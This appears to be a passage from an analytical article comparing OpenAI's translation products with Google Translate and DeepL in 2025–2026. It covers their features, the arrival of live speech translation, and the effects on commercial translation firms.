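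Google Translate's website gets hundreds of millions of visits a month by outside estimates, not counting its phone apps or the translations Google shows in its search results. Google said in 2016 that the service already had more than 500 million users and translated over 100 billion words a day. ChatGPT's roughly 100 million daily translation messages would have to average 1,000 words each to match that. Some people paste in whole reports, but most messages are surely much shorter. So even ChatGPT probably translated far less than Google in 2025, and OpenAI's translation page can only have had a small part of the chatbot's audience.

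### The two as products

Android Authority thought in January that the launch could start a much bigger rivalry if OpenAI added languages and more kinds of input. OpenAI did add languages to the page. The other improvements came to ChatGPT itself, so the fairest comparison has three columns:

| | ChatGPT Translate, January 2026 | ChatGPT, autumn 2026 | Google Translate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone app | No | Yes | Yes |
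| Works offline | No | No | Yes, for languages downloaded in advance |
| Photos | No | Yes | Yes |
| Documents | No | Yes, with an account | Yes |
| Live conversation | No | Yes, since July | Yes |
| Follow-up questions | Only after moving to ChatGPT | Yes | In some countries, since February |

Google also translates whole websites in place, so a reader can browse a foreign shop in their own language. On OpenAI's page, a visitor would have had to copy the text over piece by piece, and The Decoder noticed an apparent limit on text length.

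The remaining difference is that ChatGPT cannot translate offline, because its models run on OpenAI's servers. Google's app can translate a sign for a traveller with no signal if they downloaded the language beforehand.

Make Tech Easier's *New ChatGPT Translate Brings Smarter Translations* recommends Google for speed and scale, DeepL for polished documents, and ChatGPT for emails and conversations where tone matters. This is a reasonable guide to what each tool is built for. The article also credits ChatGPT with a better grasp of slang and idioms, but that difference has narrowed since Google added Gemini to its own translator.

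### What Google did

Google made its largest changes before OpenAI's page appeared. On 12 December 2025, along with the Gemini upgrade for text, it extended live translation through headphones. heise's *Google integrates AI into Translate and expands learning tool* reports that the feature had previously worked only with Google's own Pixel Buds. The trial version worked with any headphones and more than 70 languages, on Android phones in the United States, Mexico and India. Yao promised to add iPhones and more countries during 2026.

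The listener hears the translation while the other person is still talking. According to Google's *Improved Gemini audio models for powerful voice interactions*, the translated speech keeps the speaker's intonation, pacing and pitch. That helps the listener tell who is speaking and whether a remark was a joke, which a flat computer voice doesn't convey.

Google's competitor here was Apple. According to heise, an iPhone update was bringing live translation through AirPods to the European Union at about the same time. Google also expanded its language lessons to nearly 20 more countries that day. In one lesson, the learner plays a waiter and practises taking orders in German. The app also now counts how many days in a row someone has studied.

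In January 2026 Google released TranslateGemma, its open translation models. They are aimed at developers, who can download a model and build it into an app, more than at people who just want a menu translated. A company can also run such a model on its own computers without sending its texts to anyone else, which neither OpenAI's page nor Google's ordinary service allows.

The dates don't support the idea that Google and OpenAI were responding to each other's releases. TranslateGemma came out the same month as ChatGPT Translate, so Google can't have trained it in response, and Google was already working on its alternative translations by then. Google's later changes could have been a response to OpenAI, but more probably to the ChatGPT chatbot, which people were already using for translation on a large scale, than to the translation page.

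### Spoken translation

OpenAI made a more serious attempt to compete with Google on 7 May 2026, when it released GPT-Realtime-Translate, which is separate from the ChatGPT Translate page and translates speech while the speaker is still talking. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) lists the price for developers as $0.034 a minute, or about $2 an hour. The German phone company Deutsche Telekom was testing the model for customer support, so that callers could speak the language they were most comfortable with. The video site Vimeo showed it translating a product video as it played.

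The model takes speech in more than 70 languages but produces it in only 13. This is enough for a lecture or a video if the audience's language is one of the 13. In a conversation, each person has to hear the other in their own language, so both languages must be among the 13, which leaves 78 possible pairs.

The announcement includes a test result from one customer, BolnaAI, which builds voice systems for India. In Hindi, Tamil and Telugu, the model's word error rate was 12.5% lower than that of any other model the company had tried. Word error rate normally measures how accurately a system transcribes speech, so the result doesn't show how good the translations were, and OpenAI chose which customers to quote.

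Live translation reached ordinary users on 8 July with GPT‑Live, a new set of voice models for ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) explains why it had been difficult before. The first version of ChatGPT Voice used three models in sequence to turn speech into text, write a reply and read it aloud, which was slow and lost information. Its successor used one model but had to wait until the user stopped talking, and it sometimes mistook a short pause for the end. GPT‑Live listens and speaks at the same time, and decides many times a second whether to talk, wait or interrupt.

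That decision is most of the difficulty in live interpreting. In the German sentence "Ich habe den Vertrag gestern nicht unterschrieben" ("I did not sign the contract yesterday"), the word for "signed" comes last. After the first four words, the speaker might be saying that they have the contract. An interpreter who starts at that point may have to correct themselves, and one who always waits for the end falls further behind with every sentence. GPT-Live can, at least in principle, choose when to start, whereas a system that only answers after a silence can't.

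Il Messaggero's *ChatGPT 5.6 traduce in tempo reale* reported that the assistant interpreted a conversation in real time at an OpenAI presentation. In Tom's Guide's *I used ChatGPT's new voice mode to translate the World Cup*, published the day after the launch, the journalist planned to use GPT-Live for all the remaining matches. That is a good sign that the feature is pleasant to use, but weaker evidence that it is accurate. A fan who can see the match on screen loses little if a remark about a substitution is mistranslated, while a patient listening to a doctor has no such help.

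OpenAI published results from several tests of the new models, covering science questions, web search, customer support for a phone company, and how people rated the flow of conversation. None of the tests covered translation. OpenAI also warned that GPT-Live may have a foreign accent or gaps in fluency in some languages. An October update was meant to make its accents more natural.

Even so, this probably matters more to Google than the page did. Free users received a smaller version of the model, in an app many already had on their phones. By July, more than 150 million people a week were talking to ChatGPT through Voice or dictation. They used it to practise languages, tell bedtime stories and get everyday help, so the figure does not measure how many people translate, but all of them could now try it without looking for a new tool. But Google and Apple had put live translation into headphones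 more than half a year earlier, and OpenAI has not yet published a test showing that its version is better.

### The translation trade

Companies that translate a lot usually use platforms that store earlier translations for reuse, enforce the firm's approved terms, and pass each text from translator to reviewer to the person who publishes it. Slator argued in January that OpenAI's page posed no immediate threat to these platforms. The page had none of these features, and many platforms had let customers adjust tone and audience for years. But Slator expected that people who got used to discussing a translation with a chatbot would start to expect the same from their tools at work.

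Events at translation companies in 2026 mostly fit this, although at least one company was under strain. DeepL had cut a quarter of its jobs by September, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Übersetzen mit eigenem Tonfall* (2026), which describes the company as turning more towards business customers and trying to hold its own against large American competitors. Nothing connects the cuts to ChatGPT Translate in particular. DeepL was competing with Google, Microsoft and general chatbots long before January, and companies also cut staff because of costs or a change of plan.

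DeepL put much of its effort into speech. In June DeepL (2026) announced that it was expanding to Silicon Valley and taking on the team and technology of the audio company Mixhalo. Two days later, in Euronews' *DeepL-Chef* (2026), its chief executive described conversations in which people speak different languages and understand each other in real time. In November the company released Aure v2, which it called its fastest model yet for translating speech (DeepL, 26 November 2026). By then OpenAI, Google, Apple and DeepL were all working on much the same product, and a page for typed text was secondary for all of them.

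DeepL can also appeal to European governments and companies that want to depend less on American technology, which OpenAI can't easily do. DeepL's founder, Jarek Kutylowski, talks about this wish for European sovereignty in Tech.eu's *DeepL boss* (2026). A ministry that shares it won't choose OpenAI just because its translations are slightly better.

By December 2026, DeepL was nevertheless advertising that customers could use its translator in ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Claude, through a standard connection that lets a chatbot use outside software. Smartling, which runs a translation platform for large companies, also brought its service to ChatGPT in September. It became an official OpenAI partner and released a ChatGPT plugin that gives a company's staff translation and workflow controls in the chat window, according to The Datatech Times' *Smartling joins OpenAI Select Network and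 launches ChatGPT plugin* (2026).

These deals support Slator's view that the controls around a translation are worth paying for. DeepL and Smartling would have little to offer ChatGPT users if companies needed only ChatGPT's own translations. The deals also carry a risk for both firms. An employee who reaches Smartling through a chat window may come to think of ChatGPT as the translator, and OpenAI decides which plugins it allows and how visible they are. Websites have long depended on Google's search engine in a similar way.

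This is weak evidence about people who translate for a living, whose work had begun to change before the page opened. Linguists in the Minnesota state office, for instance, had been correcting ChatGPT's drafts since 2024. A translator who lost a client in 2026 may have lost it to ChatGPT, DeepL, Google or a cheaper translator who uses all three. OpenAI's page is one of the less likely causes, because it couldn't open a document or store a client's terminology, and much of what people typed into it was probably text nobody would have paid to have translated.
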